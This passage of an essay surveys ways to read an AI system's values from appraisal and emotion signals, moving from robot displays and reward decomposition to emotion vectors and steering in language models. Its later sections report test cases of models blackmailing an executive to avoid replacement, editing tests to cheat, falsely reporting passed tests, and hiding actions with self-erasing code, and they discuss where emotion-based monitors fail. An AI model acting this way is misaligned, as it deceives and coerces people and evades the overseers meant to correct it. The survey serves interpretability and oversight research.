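Another option is to tag each reading with the goal it refers to, much as EMA attaches its appraisals to particular propositions. Each robot's panel might then show "late parcel: relevant" or "reprimand: relevant". But the reprimand-avoiding robot also has reason to care about late parcels, because they lead to reprimands, and the delivery robot may care about reprimands if getting too many would take it out of service. Both panels could then show both tags. To tell the robots apart, the tags would have to distinguish what each robot wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else.

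### How people infer goals from emotional displays

People routinely infer someone's goals from their emotions. If a colleague smiles when a meeting is cancelled, you conclude they didn't want to go. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues call this reverse appraisal in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*. Appraisal produces an emotion from an event and a person's mental state, so an observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can guess the mental state.

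They tested the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan. One version of Ethan showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. The other showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploiting the participant. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second.

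In a second experiment, 926 people imagined one round of the game and saw Ethan's reaction as a facial expression, as text, as both, or not at all. The text stated the appraisals directly. Joy became "I like this outcome", and regret became "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it". Participants then rated how likely Ethan was to cooperate next time, from 1 to 7:

| Ethan's reaction | No reaction shown | Face only | Text only |
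|---|---|---|---|
| Joy after mutual cooperation | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 |
| Regret after mutual cooperation | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 |
| Joy after exploiting the participant | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 |
| Regret after exploiting the participant | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 |

The text worked about as well as the face, which is encouraging for panel design. Joy after exploitation made no significant difference, perhaps because participants had already learned what they needed to know from Ethan's behaviour. Regret made Ethan seem less cooperative after one outcome and more cooperative after the other, so an observer needs to know the event to interpret the emotion.

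In a later experiment with 1,256 people, participants took anger to mean that Ethan disliked the outcome and blamed them for it. De Melo and colleagues found that these perceived appraisals accounted for much of the displays' effect on what people expected Ethan to do. They tested only goal congruence and blame, so the experiments provide no evidence about how people interpret a reading like "cannot cope".

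The first experiment also shows a risk of relying on such displays. Both versions of Ethan chose their moves by the same rule: defect first, then copy the participant's previous move. Only their scripted faces differed, yet participants treated them as if they had different intentions. People readily infer goals from displays, so a designer can use a display to make them infer a goal the agent doesn't have.

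### What people add to the evidence

If a display fits many goals, people must use something besides the display to choose between them. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) suggests, based on a model, that they use assumptions about what other people tend to want.

The model covers a British game show in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers learn what a player chose and predict how that player will feel about the outcome. The model imitates them in three steps:

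1. It infers the player's preferences and beliefs from the choice. Besides money, the player may dislike getting more than the other person, dislike getting less, and care what the audience thinks about each of these motives.
2. It computes appraisals of the outcome from those preferences and beliefs, such as how good the result was, how far it differed from what the player expected, and how things would have gone if either player had chosen differently.
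3. It converts the appraisals into predictions for 20 emotions, using a relationship learned from people's answers.

The first step uses Bayes' rule:

P(preferences, beliefs | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences, beliefs) × P(preferences, beliefs)

The last term is what the observer assumed before seeing the choice. Houlihan and colleagues call recovering someone's motives from a single choice an "ill-posed inverse problem", meaning that the choice alone doesn't determine the answer. The model and the human observers still reached similar answers.

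When a player publicly split the money, observers concluded that the player cared more about both fairness and looking fair. These motives closely resemble the two robots' goals. In an anonymous game, where reputation doesn't matter, a player who only wanted to look fair would have no reason to split.

Preferences about money alone could not account for observers' predictions. The social preferences contributed to predictions of nearly every emotion, so people seem to have a fairly rich theory of what players want. But the study measured how closely the model matched the observers and did not test whether either was right about the players' feelings. The researchers note that people make systematic errors about others' emotions in some situations.

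Those assumptions are a reasonable starting point for judging a person, because most people care about money, fairness and reputation. An observer has much less reason to apply them to a robot. Someone who sees "relevant, cannot cope" on its panel will probably imagine a conscientious courier, because a person in the same position would probably be one, but the robot's training might not have made it conscientious.

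### Emotional displays for robots that learn

Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, propose that a learning robot should display the joy, distress, hope and fear that Broekens's theory derives from temporal-difference errors. When a robot does something ineffective, an observer can't tell whether it has learned the wrong thing and needs correcting, or knows a better option and is just experimenting.

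They illustrate this with a new household robot that wanders around a bedroom. Its owner thinks it is lost and leads it back to the living room, but it returns. In a second version, the robot looks joyful while it wanders, then distressed and finally afraid as the owner pushes it away. The owner concludes that it is learning something useful and leaves it alone. When the owner asks for a drink, the robot shows hope and goes to fetch one.

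The owner is right in this story, because the robot gets an intrinsic reward for reducing its uncertainty about the room. But a robot that preferred to be away from people would also look joyful in an empty bedroom and distressed when someone pushed it out. The display distinguishes these two goals only when the situation changes. At the request for a drink, for example, the second robot would presumably show fear because it would have to return to its owner.

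Broekens and Chetouani wrote a position paper and did not test their proposal on users. They describe an experiment by other researchers in which people preferred an expressive robot that made a mistake and tried to correct it over a more efficient robot that did not communicate. This is evidence that people like expressive robots, but it doesn't show that people understand them better. It also raises the possibility that a pleasant display could make people tolerate worse performance.

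They also list several open problems. Repeated negative errors might be easier to understand as frustration than as distress. Nobody has established how strong an expression should be or how long it should last. In an earlier, unpublished version, Broekens scaled the errors so that reward size did not affect the robot's face. That may look more natural, but it removes the information about reward size that the errors could have added to behaviour.

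People may also expect an agent's emotion to affect its behavior. If a robot looks afraid, its owner will probably assume that it is about to avoid whatever it fears, which is wrong if the display is only a read-out. Broekens had earlier argued that people would understand a robot's fear more easily if it came from the way the robot learns, because they know what it is like to be afraid while learning. That familiarity could mislead them if the robot's fear doesn't work like theirs.

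### Splitting up the expected reward

Reward decomposition shows what an agent expects to gain without using emotions at all. The agent learns a separate value for each part of its reward, and the parts add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Suppose both robots decide to try the side entrance, and each estimates that this is 0.60 points better than waiting. Their total values look the same, but the parts might not:

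| Robot | Gain from delivery | Gain from avoiding a reprimand | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The inspector can now tell the robots apart at the first locked door, without waiting for an unusual day. If the robot always chooses the action with the highest total, the inspector can also use the numbers to explain its choice. If a separate network chooses the agent's actions, as in PPO, the numbers show the critic's predictions, which may not be the reason the agent acted.

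Separate numbers don't automatically make an agent easy to understand. In a 2019 experiment, Anderson and colleagues tested how well 124 people understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing the parts of the agent's expected reward, another saw maps of what it was attending to, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

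A decomposition also has only the parts that its designers put into the reward. If they measure delivery by barcode scans, the "delivery" column shows how many scans the robot expects, including scans of parcels that it keeps. The robot may also have learned to avoid reprimands because this usually leads to scans, but the decomposition would have no column for reprimands. Reward decomposition is therefore very good at showing which of the designers' rewards is driving a choice, but poor at revealing a goal they never wrote down.

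### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck makes an agent base its decisions on variables that people can name. One part of the network turns camera images into concepts such as "door locked" and "trolley ahead". A second part chooses an action using only those concepts. An inspector can read the concepts, overwrite one, and see whether the action changes. This differs from a read-out, which need not affect the agent's actions.

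Delfosse and colleagues used this approach in 2024 on Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The bottleneck showed that an agent was relying on the position of its opponent's paddle, which usually matches the ball's position because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball closely. The agent played well until the researchers hid the opponent, then failed even though the ball was still visible. Knowing the problem, they could remove the opponent's paddle from the inputs and train an agent that watched the ball.

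Appraisal readings would probably have missed this fault. The agent was winning ordinary games, so its goal congruence and coping potential should have been high. Those readings would have accurately reflected how the game was going without showing what the agent was relying on. The fault also wasn't in the agent's goal, since it could want to win points and still depend on the wrong object to do it.

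Even if decisions are guaranteed to use only named concepts, a named variable can also carry unnamed information, a problem called leakage. Suppose "door locked" is a number between 0 and 1. During training, the network might learn to output 0.94 when the door is locked and the dispatcher is watching, and 0.91 when the door is locked and nobody is watching. An inspector would read both as "locked", but the second part of the network could use the difference to hurry only when the dispatcher is watching.

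Rounding the variable to 0 or 1 would remove this signal, but it would also remove genuine uncertainty about the door. The inspector can check for leakage by training a simple model to predict, from the concept values alone, whether the dispatcher is present. If the model succeeds among cases where the named concepts are the same, the values contain information beyond what their labels describe.

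A designer could build a bottleneck from appraisals, so that the robot acts only on relevance, congruence and coping potential. But these variables are too broad to include details the robot needs, such as the direction of the side entrance. Training would then favour any way of hiding those details in the decimal places of the appraisal scores. A larger set of plain concepts would reduce this pressure but give the inspector more to read.

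### Byrnes's thought assessors

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, proposes a much larger set of readings. The idea is part of a series first published in 2022 and revised in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, one system learns about the world from scratch, while another contains innate drives and reactions. The innate system can register pain and sweetness but has no concept of cakes or tax law, so it needs a translation of the learning system's thoughts.

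Byrnes suggests that "thought assessors" provide this translation. Each is a small predictor that learns from experience to forecast one innate signal. If someone considers eating a cake, one assessor might predict a sweet taste and another might predict a change in a stress hormone. The brain might have hundreds or thousands of assessors, and their predictions together form a scorecard for each thought. The innate system keeps or drops the thought based partly on this scorecard. This account of the brain is still a hypothesis.

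An AI system built this way could have separate assessors for drives such as curiosity, helping people and following norms. Developers could then see which drive made a plan attractive, even if they didn't understand the plan. Suppose the delivery robot spends an hour studying the building's lift schedule. Its thoughts about lifts might be hard to interpret, but the scorecard could show that the robot favours the plan because it expects fewer reprimands.

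This resembles reward decomposition, except that some assessors can predict things that aren't rewarded. It also avoids part of a problem Byrnes sees in interpreting the learned world-model directly. In the revised series, Byrnes warns that some of the world-model's entries may be impossible to describe, that there could be millions of them, that they keep changing as the system learns, and that a company that keeps pausing its system to study them may lose to a less careful competitor. Developers can read a scorecard without pausing the system, and the quantity each assessor predicts stays fixed.

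Byrnes regards the scorecard as a poor imitation of real interpretability, because it covers only questions that somebody chose in advance. Assessors can also be wrong, because they learn mainly from direct experience and may not reflect what the agent knows in other ways. In Byrnes's example, a person who has never taken cocaine can know that its effects are intense and still feel almost nothing at the thought of taking it. Similarly, a robot could know from its map that a plan would block a fire exit, while its "breaks a norm" assessor still gave a low reading because it had not been trained on such a case.

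The agent may also be able to influence its own assessors. People can bring on tears by imagining something sad, and they sometimes talk themselves into liking a plan. Byrnes considers it an open question whether developers could trust a scorecard in a very capable system. He treats this as essentially the same question as whether the system's learned goals match the reward its designers gave it. If he is right, developers can't use the scorecard alone to tell whether the goals match the reward.

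### Testing a reading

An inspector who wants to use a reading as evidence of what an agent values could check whether the reading is accurate and complete, whether the agent uses it, and whether all of this still holds in new situations.

To check a reading's accuracy, the inspector can change only what is at stake. If the reward for a parcel rises from 1 point to 5, the relevance of a locked door to the delivery robot should rise too. A relevance reading based only on distance would not change, so it would fail this check.

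The readings are complete if they leave out nothing important that the agent acts on. To test this, the inspector could train a model to predict the robot's choices from the readings, then add another fact and see whether the predictions improve. Suppose the readings alone predict 70% of choices, and adding whether the dispatcher is watching raises this to 90%. The robot's behaviour then depends on the dispatcher in a way the panel doesn't show. The inspector should round the readings before the test, because information leaked into the decimals could make them look more complete than they are.

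The inspector can test whether the agent uses a reading by overwriting it and watching how the agent's behaviour changes. This can also help identify the goal. If each robot has a reading for "reprimand expected", setting it to zero should make the second robot stop hurrying and have little effect on the first. The size and direction of the effect matter, because leakage could make a variable influence behaviour for reasons unrelated to its name.

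The inspector then has to repeat these checks in other settings and after further training. Broekens warns that small differences between test scenarios can greatly change results in this field, and the Pong agent looked fine until its opponent disappeared. The two delivery robots could pass every check during office hours, when the dispatcher is always watching and every late parcel brings a complaint. The difference in what they want might first show on a night shift, when the dispatcher has gone home and only one robot still treats a locked door as a problem.

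## What happens when emotion signals inside language models are read and steered?

Designers built nearly all the appraisal variables described so far, so an inspector could look up the formula behind a reading. Emotion signals inside language models develop during training, without anyone designing them. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text written mostly by people. What people write depends partly on how they feel and how they see their situation, so representing both helps the model predict the text. Researchers have found such representations, but they had to infer what each one meant from when it was active and what happened when they changed it.

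A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for each token. These lists are the model's internal activity.

### Appraisals in a small model

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for appraisals directly. They used 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events, whose writers had also named the emotion they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible. Ten open models named the writer's emotion from each description. The researchers kept only the cases where model and writer agreed, at least 2,700 per model, so the results describe how models reach correct answers.

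They then trained probes, which are simple models that read a concept from a network's internal activity. An appraisal probe has the form:

estimated appraisal = v · x + b

Here x is the activity at one layer, v is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If a probe works on new descriptions, the activity contains information about the appraisal, but the model may not be using that information. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the activity itself:

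x ← x + β z / |z|

The direction z is the part of v that the other appraisals don't share, and β sets the strength of the change. This is called steering. These are the results at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers:

| Change to the activity | Emotions the model named more often |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| Someone else more responsible | Anger |
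| Someone else less responsible | Guilt |

Appraisal theory predicts all of these. The same change at earlier layers gave results that made no psychological sense, and at later layers it had no effect. Probes and other interventions also suggested that all ten models determine an emotion around their middle layers, but Tak and colleagues steered appraisals only in this one small model. They add that the appraisals might only be correlated with the emotions inside the model.

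Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *CAREBench*. They gave six models longer stories from people's lives, with written reasoning about how the person had appraised the event, and then swapped in reasoning that led to a different appraisal. The models that predicted emotions well were not always the ones whose predictions shifted in the right direction. Some models may infer the emotion directly from the type of story, without using the appraisal.

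In both studies, the models assessed the situation and emotions of a person in a story, so the results don't show that a model evaluates events against its own goals.

### 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They looked for emotions instead of appraisals:

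1. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
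4. They removed the main directions in which activity varies on emotionally neutral text.

This gives an emotion vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to that emotion. Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) over stories about fear and (3, 2) over all the stories. The fear vector would be the difference, (2, 0). A text that produced a larger first number would score higher for fear, and steering toward fear would mean adding a positive multiple of (2, 0) to the activity as the model runs.

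The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol for pain and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the prompts differed by a single digit and the user expressed no fear. This result looks the most like an appraisal, because the activity depends on what the event means for somebody's well-being.

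The vectors are also arranged much as psychologists would expect. The direction along which they differ most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the next correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, since they would expect similar structure in much simpler models of word meaning.

### Reading and changing preferences

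Emotion vectors should be related to a model's choices if they are to help anyone inspect its values. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

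They then measured the activation of the emotion vectors while the model read each activity by itself. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated at 0.71 with an activity's score, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74. So a reading taken before any choice predicts fairly well what the model will choose.

Next they steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option with a 50% chance of being chosen would rise to about 77% with "blissful" and fall to about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

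This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's stated choices, but it doesn't show how. Fraud may activate the "hostile" vector simply because fraud is hostile. Adding the vector to "format data into tables" might then make a harmless activity look harmful, and the model would turn it down without any change in its values. An inspector would see a changed choice whether steering altered the model's values or only how it judged the activity, but only the first could correct its values.

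The link to pleasant emotions may not hold in other models either. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Across the models in that report, emotion readings on preferred tasks had correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal, but −0.14 to 0.22 with pleasantness.

### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes two tests of misbehaviour. In one, the model acts as an email assistant called Alex. It reads company emails showing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The "desperate" vector spikes as the model notes how little time it has left and decides to use blackmail.

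An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the early version toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised its rate to 72%, and that steering it the opposite way cut the rate to 0%.

Those numbers suggest a simple rule, that negative emotions are dangerous and positive ones are safe. The results for other emotions don't fit it. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, draws attention to one of them, that "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common:

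| Change to the activity | Effect |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Moderately more "angry" | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | The model tells the whole company about the affair and loses its leverage |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| More "happy" | Less blackmail |
| More "sad" | Less blackmail |

A developer trying to rid the model of unpleasant emotions might therefore remove nervousness, which seems to restrain the model. The anger result shows a different danger, because a developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would see strong anger as an improvement, even though the model was still using the same information to do harm.

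The other test used coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test cases, and fell once the tests passed. Steering toward "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it.

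When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated, wrote in capital letters and talked openly about cheating. When they added "desperate", it cheated about as much, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. In those cases, a person or program reading only the text would have seen no sign of desperation. This is the best argument so far for reading internal signals, though desperation that arises by itself might leave more of a trace in the text than desperation the researchers added.

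### Do other models have the same vectors?

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction on two small open models with nine stories per emotion. The main direction reached a correlation with human ratings of pleasantness of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, close to the 0.81 for Claude. Arousal was less reliable. Its correlation reached 0.41 to 0.45 with stories written by the Gemma model, but never got above 0.21 with stories written by Apertus.

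The signal also appeared at different depths in the two models, so a monitor can't simply read the same relative depth in every model. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaked around layer 16 of 42 and then largely disappeared from the main direction, while in Apertus-8B it emerged only in the second half of the network.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original method much more closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study examined Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained as an assistant. The correlation was 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal, but Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated because it depended on using all 171 emotions and a late layer. The arrangement of the emotions evidently doesn't depend on assistant training.

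The emotion signal may not depend on much processing either. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness in the model's starting list of numbers for each word, before any layer had processed it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used no language model. Barenholtz averaged fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other, over stories written to avoid naming the emotion. Such stories still use related words, such as "funeral" in a story about grief. Using these averages, Barenholtz identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

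So a successful probe is weak evidence that a model evaluates anything. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test cases like the Tylenol doses, where almost all the words stay the same, and that the comparison doesn't cover the steering results. Neither van der Ben and colleagues nor Hollowell tried steering, so their replications support the findings about how the vectors are arranged but don't test their effects on behaviour.

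### A signal that the task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tested behaviour in open models. Their signal, called task badness, is closer to an appraisal than to an emotion. They had models write stories about 50 ordinary projects, such as tuning a piano or merging code, in which the work went either well or badly. The stories couldn't use emotional words or state how the work was going, and none involved cheating. The difference in average activity between the two kinds of story gives a direction that resembles low goal congruence.

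They checked it with a sentence saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten failures, but didn't rise in the same way with the number of seconds.

The main experiment gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests and told it not to edit them. The honest response is to report that the task is impossible. On one such task the model cheated 97% of the time, usually by editing a test. Subtracting different directions at the same strength gave these rates:

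| Direction subtracted | Cheating |
|---|---|
| Task badness | 39% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Random direction | About 97% |

This result, from a different company's model, supports Anthropic's finding about desperation and suggests that a signal about the task can work better than a single emotion. Nostalgia also reduced cheating, by 14 percentage points, despite having no obvious connection to the task, which is a reason for caution.

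In other models, subtracting task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% (GPT-OSS-20B) and from 42% to 20% (Gemma-4-31B). But it made no difference to Gemma in a business task where the instructions didn't say clearly whether copying a competitor's work was allowed. The researchers suggest the signal drives cheating only when the model recognises it as cheating. If so, steering would not help with violations a model doesn't recognise.

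Turning the steering up further in Qwen seemed at first to solve the problem:

| Strength subtracted | Cheating | Honest replies that mention the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the highest strength, the model stopped cheating because it no longer registered that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed right after receiving a message that it had failed. This closely resembles wishful thinking in EMA, except that the researchers caused it from outside. Ordinary checks could easily miss it, since the same model still solved the solvable version of the task in all 20 attempts, where its belief that it had passed was true.

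### What a monitor could tell

Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in vectors like "desperate" as an early warning of misbehaviour. One signal might cover many situations, so developers wouldn't need to list every kind of misbehaviour. The experiments in Qwen show how well this might work on hard tasks.

In runs where the model cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activity over the ten turns before the first edit to a test. In honest runs it rose by about 0.2 percentage points. The two groups separated around five turns before the edit, which would give a monitor time to act. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run would show the larger rise 77% of the time.

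A fixed alarm level works much less well. In 73% of the honest runs, the reading at some point reached the level at which cheating runs typically cheat. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 runs on equally hard tasks, and the model cheats in 10 of them. An alarm at that level might catch all 10, but it would also go off in about 723 honest runs, so only about 1 alarm in 73 would come from a cheating run. GPT-OSS-20B did not show the rise either, because its failing runs had high readings whether or not the model cheated.

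The monitor also has to take readings at the right time. After Qwen edited the tests, its reading fell to 0.8%, near the level of runs on a task it could solve, while honest runs that kept failing stayed at 5.6% to the end. Someone who checked only the last few turns would therefore see higher readings in the honest runs than in the cheating ones.

Emotion vectors are also local. They represent the emotion relevant to the current text, not a lasting state of the assistant. While the model reads the executive's frantic emails, the "desperate" vector is active for the executive. While the model writes a story, the vectors track the characters' emotions. Williams reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but that the model uses the same two sets whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or someone in a story.

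A monitor that flagged every activation of "desperate" would therefore flag every user facing eviction. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing where in the conversation to read the signal. Across eight prompts where the user's mood differed from the emotion of a fitting reply, Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings at the marker that opens the assistant's turn had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. But this doesn't help once the assistant starts writing dialogue for a desperate character.

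Information about emotions can carry over even though the signals are local. The model can use its earlier activity when it processes each new token, and Sofroniew and colleagues think it could track a character's emotions this way. The long build-up in Qwen fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the record of failures stays in the conversation and the model evaluates it afresh at every turn.

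Even when an emotion signal accurately detects trouble, it reveals little about values. The "desperate" signal was active when Claude faced replacement, when its code kept failing and when it was running out of tokens. As with the two delivery robots at the locked door, the same reading may involve quite different goals in each case.

### Emotions or situations?

Peiris argues that the vectors may reflect the model's situation rather than emotions. The model might represent features such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a search for emotions would find only part of what the model represents.

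The report on Claude Mythos Preview gives this view some support. Steering toward positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, such as crossing boundaries it should have respected, and steering toward negative ones made it take fewer. A "perfectionist" personality vector also reduced destructive actions, although perfectionism isn't an emotion. In another case, the model failed to prove a statement that has no proof, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose while it confidently presented a wrong answer. Peiris thinks the vectors tracked whether the model had an answer to present.

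That last case is less odd than Peiris suggests, because people also feel satisfied with wrong answers. Appraisal theory predicts this, since an appraisal depends on what someone believes. Plenty of desperate people also act calmly, which weakens Peiris's argument that the text should sound desperate if desperation were driving the cheating.

The strongest part of the argument is that an emotion monitor might miss some of the most serious misbehaviour in the same report, where the model hid what it had done, for example by writing code that erased itself. Anthropic analysed those episodes with features that an algorithm had found in the model's activity without a list of emotions to look for. Features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active. The report gives no emotion readings for these episodes, and if the readings were flat, an emotion monitor would miss them. Running both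 tools on the same episodes would show whether that happens.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found some contrary evidence. They split task badness into the part that 53 emotion directions could account for and the remainder. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%. The emotional part therefore had more influence, at least in this model and task. But emotion directions come from stories about situations, so the split can't fully separate emotion from situation.

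### Which criticisms matter for prediction and correction

Goldenberg and Gross think Claude represents concepts of emotion but does not have functional emotions. In their view, an emotion has to interpret a situation and then reorganise how the whole system works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act for as long as the episode lasts. They see partial evidence of interpretation in Claude but no reorganisation. They also note that the same emotion produces varying patterns in human brains, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear is than fear itself.

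Goldenberg and Gross may be right about the word "emotion", but most of their argument doesn't matter to an inspector, who can use a signal whether or not it is an emotion. Consistency is an advantage, because a vector that meant something different in every conversation would be useless for monitoring. Duration does matter, since a signal that doesn't last has to be read continuously. Developers would also want to know if Claude's attention narrowed under "fear". The absence of such effects is less certain than Goldenberg and Gross imply because, as Williams points out, the main studies never tested whether these signals bias a model's attention, memory or judgement.

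Williams asks whether language models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure, and concludes that the evidence doesn't separate these from preferences, value judgements, beliefs about somebody's feelings or role-play. Pleasure normally makes a creature seek more of something, and displeasure makes it seek less. Sofroniew and colleagues never steered along the overall pleasantness direction to see whether it had these effects.

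For some purposes, an alternative on this list would be more useful than a real emotion. Williams describes work by Han and colleagues, who trained a small model on a text maze in which one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. The difference between the two outcomes gave a direction that also distinguished success from failure on unrelated maths problems. Pushing the model toward the penalty end made it express self-doubt, recheck its reasoning and report less confidence. Williams objects that this is an estimate of progress, which a chess player could make without feeling anything. Such an estimate would be enough for an inspector who wants to read goal congruence.

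Evidence of a preference would also be useful, since it bears directly on values. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found a direction that controlled which tasks Gemma-3-27B chose, though steering did not have this effect in a larger model. Removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged. Adding a large amount of a direction can therefore change a model's behaviour even if the direction normally has little effect. The same caution applies to task badness, because the steering that cut cheating to 39% was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack.

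A model that blackmails someone while playing a cornered employee does the same damage as one acting on a drive of its own, but the two would misbehave in different circumstances. If the desperation measured in the model belongs to a role, it might disappear when the prompt is less dramatic and return when a user assigns a different character. Measurements taken from the usual assistant would then be a poor guide to the model in other roles. Developers can test this by repeating the measurements with several personas.

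The distinction between a judgement and a motive matters most for correction. If "this is going badly" is partly the model's belief about its work, subtracting it makes the model wrong as well as calm, as happened in Qwen at high strength. Developers want a model that detects that it is failing and still doesn't cheat. At moderate strength Qwen came closer, still recognising the contradiction in the tests while cheating much less. A developer can check for this by giving the steered model an impossible task and counting how often it reports the failure and how often it cheats.

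## What happens to such a signal when training acts on it?

Steering affects a model only while it runs, but training changes the model itself. Developers retrain their models often, so a signal that an inspector has checked carefully in one version may mean something else in the next.

Training can shift the readings even when nobody intends it to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acquired its emotion vectors mostly by learning to predict text, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that its later training as an assistant made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. A developer who had set an alarm threshold for "gloomy" before that training would probably have had to reset it afterwards.

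### A maze of meaningless symbols

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) ran the maze experiment mentioned earlier to study how reward affects a model's internal activity when the task has no emotional content. The symbols were emoji with no obvious good or bad associations: a ruler to reach, a card index to avoid and a receipt for ordinary steps. davidafrica, who repeated the experiment in *functional-wellbeing*, reports that the ruler added 20 points, the card index subtracted 10, and each ordinary step subtracted 0.1.

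The researchers then averaged the models' activity over choices that led to the ruler and subtracted the average over the other choices. This gave a reward vector, and the same calculation for the card index gave a punishment vector. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, as if they were the two ends of one scale. Han and colleagues call this scale a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system's goals. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and Williams thinks the axis may only be an estimate of progress.

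The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. davidafrica measured −0.86 in Qwen3-14B, −0.54 in the smaller Qwen3-4B, and +0.09 in a Llama model that had not mastered the maze. The −0.54 is weak evidence of a shared scale, because subtracting the other averages pushes the two vectors apart and would give a cosine of −0.5 if the three averages were equally far from each other. The −0.86 is much harder to explain this way.

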